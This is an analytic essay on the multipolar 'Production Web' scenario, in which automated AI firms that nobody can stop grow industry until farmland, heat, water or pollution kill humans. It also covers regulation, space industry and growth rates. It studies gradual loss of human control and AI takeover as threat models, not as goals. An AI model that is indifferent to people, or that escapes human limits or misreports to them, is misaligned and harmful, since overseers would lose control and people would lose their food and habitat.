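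Bessent described the plans on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two countries expect to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and they will alert each other directly to serious incidents. After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". Neither government has explained what these would contain, when they would be negotiated or how they would be applied. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a statement from China's state news agency in which Xi called for joint work to keep AI under human control.

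An alert channel could stop one country from mistaking the other's runaway AI agents for a deliberate attack, and could spread news of a danger a company had discovered. But the channel is for incidents, and in the Production Web the damage comes from companies working normally. Trump has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle the technology, which would seem to exclude a treaty body with inspectors. He has already changed his position on guardrails once this autumn, so he could change it again.

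### Companies, states and Congress

The voluntary accord that six American technology leaders signed with the White House in September relies largely on measures such as safety audits, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). If an auditor finds that a company's monitoring doesn't work, the accord can't compel the company to fix it. No Chinese company signed the accord.

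In July, employees of AI companies petitioned for tools to slow AI development. A future treaty would need those tools, but the petition alone does not slow development. Employees could do more by refusing to work, as long as their companies still need them. Developers' pauses after this year's incidents were voluntary, so the companies can reverse them.

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, is binding law. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks and to report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover and order them to withdraw a model from the European market. The Commission could therefore keep a dangerous management system out of European firms, but not out of firms elsewhere whose pollution reaches Europe. The act also exempts military uses.

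In the United States, California passed a law in 2025 requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Other states have had trouble passing or keeping strict rules. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, while the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI were challenging the original in court. A privacy group quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) said the replacement removed many safety and testing requirements. An executive order from December 2025 also created a federal task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws.

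In Utah, a Republican bill would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It passed a House committee without opposition but died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to try again (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

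These cases partly resemble version 1c, in that Trump opposes restrictions because he sees AI as vital to competing with other countries. But in version 1c each government loosens its own rules to attract companies, whereas in Utah and Colorado the national government pressured states that had wanted stricter rules.

Congress may move in the other direction. Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control in January 2027. According to Lau and colleagues, they will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, short of the two-thirds needed to override a Trump veto without Republican votes. The most prominent House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would originally have barred states from adding their own rules on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure. One of its two sponsors is now rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive. The new version would also require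 audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. These audits could give the government early warning of rapid economic change, but they wouldn't limit it.

Some proposals go further. Some lawmakers want certain companies to keep a "kill switch" for their systems. The switch could stop a group of rogue agents, but a government would hesitate to use it on the systems that deliver its citizens' food. Senator Bernie Sanders proposes a permanent ban on superintelligence, and a new group called Irreplaceable is campaigning to halt all development of the most advanced AI. A halt could prevent the extinction scenario from starting in the United States if it came before companies had the systems they needed to automate. A ban on superintelligence alone might not, because Critch and Krueger's definition of a technology that humans can't stop doesn't require superintelligence.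 Neither measure would bind China without a treaty.

The main obstacle for a company that poisons a river may be environmental law rather than AI law. Most countries already have environmental laws that apply to a factory whether people or machines run it, and agencies that measure pollution and fine or close offenders. For the Production Web to ruin the habitat, governments would have to weaken those laws, stop enforcing them, or approve so many sites that their permitted pollution added up to a fatal amount. Courts and inspectors could resist weaker laws and lax enforcement for some time. The buildup of permitted pollution would be harder to prevent, because permits usually limit what each site may emit, and a country can keep approving new sites.

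## Growth confined to Earth and its physical effects on humans

An economy that nobody can stop will kill everyone only if it damages enough of the land, water, air or climate that people need before it moves off the Earth or someone makes it spare the places where people can live. It would probably never do enough damage if it stopped growing at twice its present size, and it might do none if it grew a millionfold among the asteroids.

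Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* lists farmland, drinking water and oxygen as the resources that run out, and Critch and Tsimerman add toxic pollution. Neither work estimates how much industry it would take to cause these effects.

Energy use is a convenient measure of industry because every mine, factory and data centre needs energy. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts world energy use in 2022 at 180,000 terawatt-hours, an average of about 20 terawatts (a terawatt is a trillion watts). Below, "30 times present use" means 30 times that average.

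AI accounts for little of the world's energy use so far. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. That is about 0.3 per cent of the world's energy use, or 1.5 per cent of the 32,402 terawatt-hours of electricity generated that year, according to Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that the agency's November forecast has data centres reaching 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with shortages of grid connections, memory chips and power equipment holding them back. Data centres' energy use would have to grow about 370-fold from its 2025 level to match the world's current use.

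The economy can also grow without a proportional rise in energy use. The IEA estimates that faster growth from AI would raise energy demand by only 1 to 4 per cent in 2035, partly because the extra output would be mostly services. Human extinction as a side effect would require more physical growth, with robots building mines, power stations and more robots.

### Farmland

In Critch and Tsimerman's story, people starve because solar panels earn more than crops. The world has about 16 million square kilometres of cropland, or about 48 million of farmland if pasture is included. Sunlight delivers roughly 200 watts per square metre to this land, averaged over day, night and the seasons. A good panel turns about a fifth of that into electricity, or about 40 watts per square metre of panel. Solar farms leave gaps between rows and yield closer to 10 watts per square metre of ground.

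| Land covered | Area (million km²) | Panels edge to edge | Multiple of present energy use | Multiple with today's spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cropland | 16 | 640 TW | 31 | 8 |
| All farmland | 48 | 1,920 TW | 94 | 23 |
| All ice-free land | 130 | 5,200 TW | 250 | 63 |

Famine would start before all cropland was gone. About a third of the calories in the world's crops go to feed animals, so people could lose a good deal of cropland and still have enough to eat if they gave up most meat and shared the remaining food, but they would be unlikely to share it evenly.

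Firms might also cover other land before farmland. The Sahara alone could supply more than 20 times present energy use if panels covered it edge to edge. But farmland is flat, has roads and power lines, and is close to existing industry, so a firm that doesn't care about food has reasons to prefer it. An economy that runs on ground solar could cause worldwide famine at between 5 and 50 times present energy use, depending on which land firms cover first and how tightly they pack the panels.

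This is the most plausible mechanism because it requires the least growth and no new technology, but it assumes that firms choose solar power. A nuclear power station produces about a gigawatt on a few square kilometres, so 640 terawatts of nuclear power would occupy an area equal to perhaps an eighth of the world's cropland. An economy that ran on nuclear power could leave most cropland untouched, but it would heat the planet much more than one that ran on solar power.

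### Waste heat

Almost all the energy that people and machines use ends up as heat. The Earth loses this heat only by radiating it into space, and it must get warmer to radiate more. Current energy use adds an average of 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, while the greenhouse gases people have emitted trap 2.7 watts. Adding one watt per square metre would take 510 terawatts, about 25 times current use.

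Balbi and Lingam calculate the warming from a simple balance between incoming and outgoing energy:

warming = 288 × [(1 + *Q*/238)^¼ − 1]

Here *Q* is the waste heat in watts per square metre, 288 is the Earth's average surface temperature in kelvin (15 °C), and 238 is the average sunlight the Earth absorbs in watts per square metre. For 10 °C of warming, *Q* has to be about 35, which is 870 times present energy use.

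The formula leaves out climate feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground. When Balbi and Lingam compared their formula with detailed climate simulations of the United States and western Europe in 2100, the formula gave 0.36 °C of warming and the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated in 2021 that, with feedbacks, about 1.2 watts per square metre would eventually warm the Earth by 1 °C. At that rate, 10 °C of warming would take 12 watts per square metre, or 300 times present energy use.

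| Warming | Likely effect | Multiple of present use, no feedbacks | Multiple with feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 °C | Ecosystems may collapse worldwide | 510 | 180 |
| 10 °C | Dangerous heat stress for many species | 870 | 300 |
| 12 °C | Large regions become too hot for humans and most other mammals | 1,050 | 360 |
| 42 °C | The planet begins to lose its water to space | 4,300 | unknown |

The right-hand column is extrapolated from an estimate made for a few degrees of warming, so its values are rough at 10 °C and unusable at 42 °C.

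The heat that energy use adds to the Earth depends on the source of the energy as well as the amount. Sunlight absorbed by a field becomes heat whether or not a solar panel turns some of it into electricity first. The panel adds heat because it is darker than the surface it covers and reflects less light back into space. If it absorbs an extra 10 per cent of the incoming sunlight compared with crops, and turns 20 per cent into electricity, then each watt of electricity adds half a watt of heat. Over bright desert sand, it might add one and a half watts. A fission plant, or a fusion plant that drives a steam turbine, adds about three watts of heat for each watt of electricity. Power beamed down from satellites adds a little over one watt per watt, because it brings in energy from sunlight that would have missed the planet.

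Solar panels on all the world's farmland would warm the Earth by only about 1.6 °C, even with feedbacks. People would starve from the loss of crops long before waste heat killed them. For heat to be the main cause of death, the economy would have to grow several hundredfold on fusion, fission or beamed power. A lack of fuel wouldn't prevent this, since the deuterium in seawater could run a fusion economy of that size for tens of millions of years.

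Greenhouse gases could do the same damage with a much smaller economy. In simulations that Katarzyna Tokarska and colleagues published in 2016, releasing five trillion tonnes of carbon, roughly what all known fossil fuel deposits contain, warmed the Earth by 6.4 to 9.5 °C. Industry now burns about ten billion tonnes a year. An automated economy ten times the size of today's could cause this warming in about 50 years if it kept burning coal and gas. Firms might not burn that much, because solar power is already cheap. Emission rules might also still be in force when the boom begins, even if the government has lost control of everything else.

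### Water

People drink very little of the water they use. Eight billion people who drink two and a half litres a day need about 7 cubic kilometres a year, while farms, factories and households withdraw about 4,000 from rivers, lakes and wells. Farms take about 70 per cent of that withdrawal, so a water shortage kills people mainly by reducing food production.

Industry consumes the most water when it cools machines by evaporation. Removing a terawatt of heat this way uses about 13 cubic kilometres of water a year. Today's data centres would together evaporate less than one cubic kilometre a year even if they used no other cooling method. An economy that used 15 times as much energy as today's and cooled everything by evaporation would use as much water as people now withdraw. At 150 times today's energy use, it would need all the water that rivers carry to the sea.

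Firms could cool machines with seawater or air instead of fresh water, and evaporated water falls again as rain. Desalination takes about 3 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre, so replacing all the fresh water that people withdraw would take about 7 per cent of present energy use, or about half a per cent if energy use grew 15-fold. Water could run out in dry regions near large industrial sites, and people there might be too poor to buy any. In a worldwide shortage, firms would have plenty of energy to make fresh water but would not be using it for people.

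### Toxic pollution

Pollution has no single lethal threshold, because some substances are thousands of times more poisonous than others. To kill people everywhere, a pollutant has to spread around the world and either last a long time or be continually emitted. Soot and other fine particles already contribute to millions of deaths a year, but they wash out of the air within weeks. Even in the most polluted cities, they shorten people's lives by years but don't wipe out the population.

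A poisonous gas that didn't break down would be much worse. If its molecules were fairly heavy, about 18 billion tonnes would raise its concentration to one part per million everywhere. The chemical industry produces a little over two billion tonnes a year in total. If the industry grew 30-fold and 1 per cent of its output were such a gas and escaped into the air, the concentration would reach one part per million in about 26 years.

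Few substances fit this description. Gases that are deadly at one part per million are usually reactive, and reactive gases don't last long in the air. Firms would also want to limit some pollutants, such as sulphur compounds and chlorine, because they corrode electronics. But nobody knows what an automated chemical industry would make, and today's firms discover many harms only after selling a product for decades. Toxic pollution is therefore the hardest mechanism to quantify. It could make large areas deadly if industry grew to a few tens of times its present size, but it would kill people everywhere only if firms happened to choose processes that release one of these few substances.

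### Oxygen

Running out of oxygen is the least plausible item on Critch's list. The atmosphere holds about 1.2 million billion tonnes of it. People live permanently at more than 5,000 metres in the Peruvian Andes, where each breath contains about half the oxygen it would at sea level. Industry would therefore have to remove roughly half of the atmosphere's oxygen before the lowlands became as hard to live in.

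Burning all known fossil fuels would use up little more than 1 per cent of the oxygen in the atmosphere. If every plant on Earth died and rotted, the loss would be below 1 per cent. Refining iron, aluminium and silicon has the opposite effect, because their ores contain oxygen and refining releases it.

One way to use up half the oxygen would be to crush iron-rich rock and let it rust. That would take about 54 million billion tonnes of basalt, enough to cover all the world's land to a depth of 125 metres. People now extract about 100 billion tonnes of material a year. An economy that mined a thousand times as much rock, and used all of it this way, would need more than 500 years, and hunger or heat would have killed people long before then.

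### Whether industry would move into space

If factories and data centres moved to space early enough, none of these thresholds would matter. Orbit is attractive because a solar panel in constant sunlight produces at least five times as much energy over a year as the same panel on the ground, and it takes up no land.

The main obstacle to generating solar power in space is the launch price. SpaceX's list price for a full load on its Falcon Heavy rocket is about $1,500 per kilogram. If a power satellite produces 100 watts per kilogram, launching it costs $15 per watt. Adjusting for the fact that it produces five times as much energy as ground panels of the same capacity brings this down to $3, compared with about $0.70 per watt for a complete solar farm on the ground. Even if the satellite itself cost nothing, the launch price would have to fall to about $350 per kilogram to match that. Ground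 solar also needs batteries at night, which makes it more expensive, so satellites could compete at a somewhat higher launch price.

The energy needed for launch is a smaller problem than the amount of equipment. A rocket like SpaceX's Starship burns about a thousand tonnes of methane to lift perhaps 100 tonnes, and satellites of this kind would generate that much energy in about two months. But producing in orbit the 20 terawatts the world uses today would take 200 million tonnes of equipment and two million Starship flights, while the world now launches a few thousand tonnes a year.

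Several companies want to start with orbital data centres, because these can send their output to Earth by radio or laser. Starcloud, an American start-up, launched a satellite carrying one Nvidia H100 chip in November 2025, and has described a future 5-gigawatt station with panels four kilometres on a side. In the same month, Google announced Project Suncatcher, under which it plans to launch two test satellites by early 2027. Google's researchers think launch prices could fall to $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s, at which point launching an orbital data centre would cost roughly as much as powering one on the ground. SpaceX asked American regulators in January 2026 for permission to launch up to a million data centre satellites.

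Independent estimates are less favourable. Andrew McCalip, an engineer at the space manufacturing company Varda, published a cost model in which an orbital data centre costs almost three times as much as a comparable one on the ground. Critics also point to radiation damage, the difficulty of repairs and the risk of collisions.

A satellite has no air or water to carry heat away, so it needs radiators. A radiator at room temperature sheds about 800 watts per square metre, counting both sides, so a 1-gigawatt station needs a little over one square kilometre of radiators besides about three square kilometres of solar panels. The radiators add weight and expense, but they don't make orbital computing impossible.

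Material from the Moon or the asteroids could make launch from Earth largely unnecessary. Lifting a kilogram off the Moon takes about a twentieth of the energy it takes from Earth, and the Moon has silicon, aluminium, iron and oxygen, though very little carbon or nitrogen. Distance would slow the early stages of a space industry. Cargo takes three days to reach the Moon and six to nine months to reach Mars, and good launch dates for Mars come only every 26 months. The BepiColombo probe, launched in 2018, takes eight years to reach Mercury. Software can be transmitted at the speed of light, so the industry would depend on these journeys only until it could make its own machines.

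Industry on Earth already has power lines, ports, repair shops and suppliers a few hours away. A firm that wanted to double its output quickly would probably build most of its new factories on Earth until rockets were much cheaper or factories on the Moon could copy themselves.

### Why growth in space may not spare the Earth

MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* argues that the size of the solar system gives an indifferent AI no reason to leave Earth its sunlight. The same applies to a firm that can build both on Earth and in orbit. If panels on a field earn more than they cost, an indifferent firm will install them even if it owns a thousand times as many in orbit. Better opportunities in space might draw investment away from Earth for a time, but once machines are cheap and plentiful, the firm can use the field as well.

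Space industry could add to the harm. Satellites that beam power down would heat the planet, and the rockets and factories needed to start a space economy would first use land and energy on Earth. Collectors around the sun would eventually dim the sunlight reaching Earth. Blocking a tenth of it would cool the planet by more than 7 °C before climate feedbacks, more than the temperature difference between the last ice age and the present. Only an economy trillions of times larger than today's could build that many collectors. It could leave a gap for sunlight to reach Earth, but because Earth orbits the sun, the collectors would have to turn aside as it passed, and someone would have to maintain them.

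Expanding industry into space greatly reduces the output lost by sparing the Earth. Once the Earth holds only a millionth of all industry, leaving the whole planet alone reduces total output by about a millionth. Even slight concern for people, a weak law or a small fine would then be enough to spare the planet.

The dangerous period is when most industry is still on Earth and is already large enough to take over the farmland. Cheap rockets would shorten this period by letting industry move into space sooner. Heat probably wouldn't force industry off Earth in time to save humans, because electronics work well at temperatures that kill people, and a planet 10 °C warmer would only make cooling them a little more expensive.

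### From mass death to extinction

Critch and Tsimerman's "omnicide" can leave a few people alive. Extinction is a much stronger claim because it requires the last survivors to die too. If 99.99 per cent of people died, about 800,000 would be left.

At the present average of 0.2 hectares of cropland per person, 800,000 survivors would need 1,600 square kilometres, a ten-thousandth of the world's cropland. Several million people lived by hunting, gathering and fishing before anyone farmed, so survivors wouldn't strictly need cropland. To starve everyone, industry would also have to take or ruin the forests, grasslands, coasts and islands, or poison the food that comes from them. Covering all ice-free land with solar panels packed edge to edge would correspond to about 250 times present energy use, several times the level needed to cause a famine.

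Heat could also do great harm without causing extinction. With 12 °C of average warming, large regions would be deadly in summer, but people could still live in high mountains or near the poles if they could grow food there. Killing everyone outdoors would take much more warming, and perhaps an economy a thousand or more times its present size.

People might survive in sealed habitats even if nobody could live outdoors. Critch and Krueger note that humans can visit space or the sea floor only when machines keep conditions safe for them, and a refuge on a ruined Earth would depend on machines in the same way. It would need a modest amount of power, though far more per person than the 100 watts a human body uses. Growing enough food under lamps takes about 10 kilowatts per person, because lamps and plants both waste most of the energy. A refuge for 10,000 people would need 100 megawatts, which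 according to the IEA is about as much as one large AI data centre uses. Bacteria that live on hydrogen can turn perhaps a fifth of the electricity used into food, which would reduce the requirement to about 500 watts per person.

At that rate, feeding eight billion people without farmland would take 4 terawatts, a fifth of present energy use. Solar panels covering the world's cropland would produce 160 times those 4 terawatts. That economy would have enough electricity to feed everyone, so if people starved, the cause would be who controlled the electricity.

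Keeping a refuge running is harder than supplying its power. In 1991, eight people began a two-year stay in Biosphere 2, a sealed set of greenhouses in Arizona. Microbes in the soil used up oxygen faster than the plants replaced it, and within 16 months the level had fallen from 21 to about 14 per cent, so the operators had to pump more in. A Chinese team did better in 2017 and 2018, when volunteers spent 370 days in Lunar Palace 1, a laboratory that recycled more than 98 per cent of its materials. Both facilities relied on electricity and equipment from outside.

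A refuge with its own 100-megawatt reactor would need roughly 200 tonnes of uranium fuel per century, which it could store in advance, but it couldn't easily store a century's worth of pumps, lamps and control chips. Since 10,000 people are too few to run the industries that make these parts, they would need either capable machines that work for them or supplies from the outside economy. If they had such machines, humans would still control a small part of the economy. Outside supplies would depend on whether any AI firm cared enough to pay for them or the refuge had something to sell.

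The refuge would also have to last. A colony waiting out a nuclear winter needs to survive for perhaps ten years, but a machine economy might never go away. If a refuge has a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, it has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. Several refuges that could resettle one another would do much better, unless they all faced the same threat, such as a firm that wanted their sites.

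Estimates of the smallest isolated population that can avoid inbreeding range from about a hundred to tens of thousands of people, so a few good refuges could be enough to prevent extinction. Nobody has built one that could run for generations without outside help. People would have to build them while they could still get materials and skilled labour, which probably means before the famine begins.

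## The speed of economic growth

Economic growth can ruin the Earth even if it isn't fast. If energy use rises by 3 per cent a year, it will take about 190 years to reach 300 times its present level, which is roughly the point at which waste heat would warm the planet by 10 °C. Faster growth makes extinction more likely because it leaves people less time to respond and to move industry into space.

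"Fast" growth can mean that output rises by a large percentage each year, that the economy changes more quickly than governments and courts can handle, or that industry fills up the Earth before it can expand elsewhere. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the second sense when it warns that AI able to design its own successor could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* includes both slow and fast stories, but Critch asks readers not to focus on the difference. His argument depends on banks and governments eventually falling behind the automated companies, not on when they do. In version 1d, a factory takes six hours to assemble and produces five more factories a day, so the number of factories could grow 300-fold in little more than three days. The slower versions give no growth rate. Critch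 allows that speed can affect the odds, since a slow war leaves more chances for someone to make peace.

The scenario requires growth that outpaces the response to it, but the growth rate doesn't have to be high. Chemists warned about the ozone layer in 1974, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol 13 years later. In 13 years, an economy grows by about half at 3 per cent a year, 18-fold at 25 per cent, and more than 8,000-fold if it doubles every year. AI advisers might help governments act sooner, but voters and foreign governments would still have to agree.

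For extinction to occur as a side effect, industry must also do its damage before it moves into space. If cheap rockets arrive on a fixed date, slower growth means there will be less industry on Earth when they do. If they arrive only once the economy reaches a certain size, the growth rate doesn't affect how much industry is on Earth by then. Very fast growth also makes long journeys a worse investment. A machine that spends nine months travelling to Mars produces nothing on the way, while the same investment on Earth would have grown by two-thirds in an economy that doubles every year.

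### From growth rates to years

If energy use grows by a fraction *g* each year, the time it takes to grow *F*-fold is

years = ln *F* ÷ ln(1 + *g*)

The table applies this to energy use 5 to 50 times the present level, the range in which solar panels could cause a worldwide famine, and to the 300-fold rise.

| Growth in energy use | Years to 5-fold | Years to 50-fold | Years to 300-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
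| 3% a year | 54 | 132 | 193 |
| 25% a year | 7 | 18 | 26 |
| One doubling every 2.2 years | 5 | 12 | 18 |
| One doubling a year | 2.3 | 5.6 | 8.2 |

The gap between the 5-fold and 50-fold columns, which mark the earliest and latest points at which famine might start, is a rough guide to how much warning people would get. The gap is 78 years if the economy grows by 3 per cent a year and just over three years if it doubles annually.

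Energy use can grow more slowly than output. In recent decades the world economy has grown by about 3 per cent a year and its energy use by a little under 2 per cent. At 2 per cent a year, energy use would take about 290 years to rise 300-fold. Output growing at 3 per cent a year would by then be about 5,000 times its present level.

An economy that mainly builds machines would have less room to save energy, because it would need so much metal. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum energy that chemistry allows, according to the part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* on power. Halving the energy needed for these metals would delay the thresholds by at most one doubling, or one year in an economy that doubles annually.

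### The case for very fast growth

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, explain how AI that could do every job might speed up growth. Factories can make more machines but not more workers, so human work limits production unless technology makes each worker more productive. Let *N* be the number of people, *h* the skill of an average person, *K* the stock of machines and computers, *c* the thinking that each unit of this stock can do, and *A* the level of technology. If AI can replace people in every mental task, the total supply of thinking is

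*A*(*hN* + *cK*)

As *K* grows, *hN* becomes too small to matter. Machines then supply nearly all the thinking as well as the physical work, and output grows as fast as the stock of computers and robots. Growiec and Prettner put the historical growth of computing hardware at 20 to 30 per cent a year, which would produce a 300-fold rise in 22 to 31 years. They assume that energy won't limit growth, but mines and power stations may not be able to expand as fast as computing hardware has.

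In 2025 Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, described an "industrial explosion" in three stages. AI first directs human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and robot factories build more robot factories, at first doubling in number about once a year. Finally, molecular-scale machines might double their number in days or weeks.

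Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, reached a similar figure for robot factories in his series *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He used US government statistics on what each industry buys from every other industry and what equipment it owns. From these he calculated how fast the economy could reproduce its own machines and buildings if robots did all the work and firms reinvested everything they made. He then added the obstacles one at a time. The table shows his results for factories that run around the clock with normal maintenance, and how long a 300-fold rise would take at each rate. A growth rate of 0.69 means one doubling a year.

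| Obstacle added | Growth rate per year | Doubling time (years) | Years to 300-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: labour is free | 0.85 | 0.8 | 6.7 |
| Cost of robots and computers | 0.79 | 0.9 | 7.2 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 1.0 | 8.1 |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 0.59 | 1.2 | 9.7 |
| People consume about half of output | 0.32 | 2.2 | 18 |

Binder assumes no new technology beyond what is needed to replace human workers, so energy use would rise in step with output.

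These rates apply only once heavy industry dominates the economy, which it doesn't now. Machinery makes up about 1 per cent of US output but would make up 17 per cent in the fastest-growing economy in Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder estimates that overall production would take several years to double after AI could do all human work. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two.

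Electricity is less than a fifth of the energy the world uses, so supplying five times present energy use from solar panels would take about 28 times as much electricity as the world generates now. If the whole world followed Binder's path and each later doubling took one or two years, it would reach that level in 9 to 12 years. That is several years longer than the 2.3 in the table above, but less time than governments took to agree on the Montreal Protocol.

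Better technology could shorten later doublings. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* also describes very thin solar panels that last only a year but take little energy to make. A power system built from them could double in ten days to a month. Binder is less sure that the rest of the economy could grow that fast, because robots and chips need long supply chains. If the whole economy doubled monthly, energy use would rise 300-fold in about eight months, and the panels would by then cover roughly all the land on Earth.

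### What could hold growth back

Energy is the tightest physical limit in Binder's calculations. Today's solar power equipment takes 1.6 years to produce enough to replace itself, and an economy running on it could double no faster than about every 1.4 years. Growing the economy fourfold with present methods would use up most of the oil. Scarcer copper, nickel and zinc would reduce growth only slightly. At about five times present energy use, the thin solar panels would need more iodine and caesium than known reserves contain, though iodine can also come from seawater and other designs may not need caesium. These limits could add years to the expansion, but they wouldn't bring growth down to 3 per cent.

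Many economists think the greater obstacle is tasks that machines can't do or speed up. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises recent work by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, in which the slowest essential tasks limit the whole economy, however cheap the others become. Davidson and colleagues reply that growth could still explode if automation spreads to the remaining tasks quickly enough. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) argues that some physical jobs may need so much computing to automate that people keep doing them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also describes how, in economic growth generally, rapid progress on some tasks can't make up for slow progress on essential ones.

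Binder answers that people who lose other jobs can take over the tasks that remain. If one task in twenty still needed people, production could grow 20-fold before workers ran out. That would be enough to cause a famine if firms covered farmland first and spaced their solar panels widely, but far too little to produce dangerous waste heat. So even a small share of tasks that machines could never do might rule out some ways of killing everyone while leaving others possible.

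Governments could also restrict automation. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and growth, leaves out rules that reserve jobs such as judge or lawyer for people, though its makers hoped to include them later. Binder expects regulation to slow the build-out but not stop it, because the profits would always tempt some state or country. A poster who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, objected that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. Binder's figures do support only the possibility. To show that an explosion is likely, he would also need evidence that AI will replace nearly all workers and that governments will allow it.

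Forecasts based on present-day AI are much lower. The Nobel-winning economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add about 1 per cent to US output over a decade. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) notes that he deliberately limited his forecast to ten years and was sceptical of longer ones. In a 2026 survey, more than 5,000 executives expected AI to raise their firms' output by an average of 0.8 per cent over three years, and nine in ten had seen no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three. We can infer little from these estimates about an economy without workers. As *The AI Industrial Explosion* points out, anyone who forecasts slow growth is in effect predicting that full automation won't happen.

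AI might overcome the remaining obstacles quickly if it sped up its own development enough. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate how strong this effect would have to be. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, and estimate that making AI training three times as efficient adds about 7 points. For progress to keep accelerating without more people or computers, those 7 points must make AI research at least three times as productive, which is a gain of roughly 15 per cent per point. They roughly estimate that the gain has been 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared. They think the effect is getting stronger and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. In a research note, METR (2026) calls the calibration a very loose first draft.

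AI research might accelerate rapidly without making the wider economy grow much faster. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI could become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at other valuable work. But the economy Binder describes doubles every year or two without AI improving further. The 9 per cent estimate is therefore more relevant to when AI might replace all workers than to how fast the economy would grow afterwards.

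### Whether people must leave the decision loop

Growiec and Prettner argue that growth can't speed up tenfold or more while people still make the important decisions. Production depends on managing firms, governing countries and commanding armies. If only people do this work, they become the scarce input, however many robots there are. Growth could still be faster than today, but a tenfold acceleration would require what they call an AI takeover. They use the term broadly, to include people voluntarily giving up decisions to cut costs or keep up with competitors, so much of what they describe is a loss of effective control in which nobody seizes power.

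People may already have lost control in any world where economic growth becomes explosive. If so, explosive growth and loss of control are not independent events.

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggests that the claim is too strong for an economy that doubles about once a year. It estimates that the economy would double in 10 or 11 months if new buildings were useful immediately, in 14 months if the money and materials in every building sat idle for a year, and in 17 months if they sat idle for two years. Waiting for a permit should slow growth less, because a firm can apply before it buys materials. People could therefore approve every new factory and still have an economy that doubled in under a year and a half.

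The number of decisions is a bigger problem than the time each one takes. If the economy grows 300-fold while the population stays the same, each inspector has 300 times as many factories to approve. People would have to decide larger questions, such as how much land industry may occupy, and leave individual sites to AI. This would keep people in effective control only if the AI followed the limits and reported honestly. Growiec and Prettner's claim is more convincing for an economy that doubles in weeks, because a month-long debate would take longer than building the next generation of factories.

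A country might still give up human approval to keep up with its rivals, even though the world as a whole could easily tolerate the delay. If one country alone made every new building stand idle for a year, its economy would grow about a quarter more slowly than the others. By the time the others had doubled about four times, in less than four years, it would have lost half its relative size.

Very fast growth could also let one competitor dominate, whereas this scenario assumes that several compete. Binder notes that if economies double every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. At 25 per cent annual growth, it would mean only about 56 per cent more. Growiec and Prettner expect one AI system eventually to dominate its rivals, because software can copy itself onto all available hardware and small differences in ability compound. Humans might also die out under a single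 dominant AI, but competition between AI firms would not be the cause.

### More time to respond, more time to lose control

Slower growth gives people longer to notice the damage and agree on limits, but the extra time helps only while they can still enforce those limits. Suppose, using invented numbers, that governments have a 5 per cent chance each year of agreeing on effective limits, and lose the power to impose any after 20 years. If the economy reaches a lethal size in 8 years, the chance that governments act in time is 34 per cent. If it takes 26 years, or even 190, the chance is 64 per cent, because governments can act only in the first 20.

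How long people keep control depends partly on why growth is slow. If it is slow because important tasks still need people, people keep some bargaining power for as long as that remains true. If governments are slowing it with rules on robots or land, they evidently still have some control, though they might lose it later. Shortages of energy or metal are more worrying, because machines could then take over nearly every job while the economy grew by only a few per cent a year. People could lose their influence decades before industry threatened their food supply, and might have no way to respond when it did.

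Shortages would also give AI firms more reason to compete with people for land and electricity. Slow growth would leave careful firms with a heavy food bill for longer. The bill's share of world output falls to a tenth of its present level once the economy has grown tenfold, which takes a little over three years if output doubles every year and 78 years if it grows by 3 per cent a year.

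## Which conditions must hold together

The extinction story assumes six conditions but may not need all of them. A condition is strictly required only if no version of the story works without it. The test is to drop one condition, keep the rest, and see whether people still die as a side effect of industrial growth.

### Telling the story without each condition

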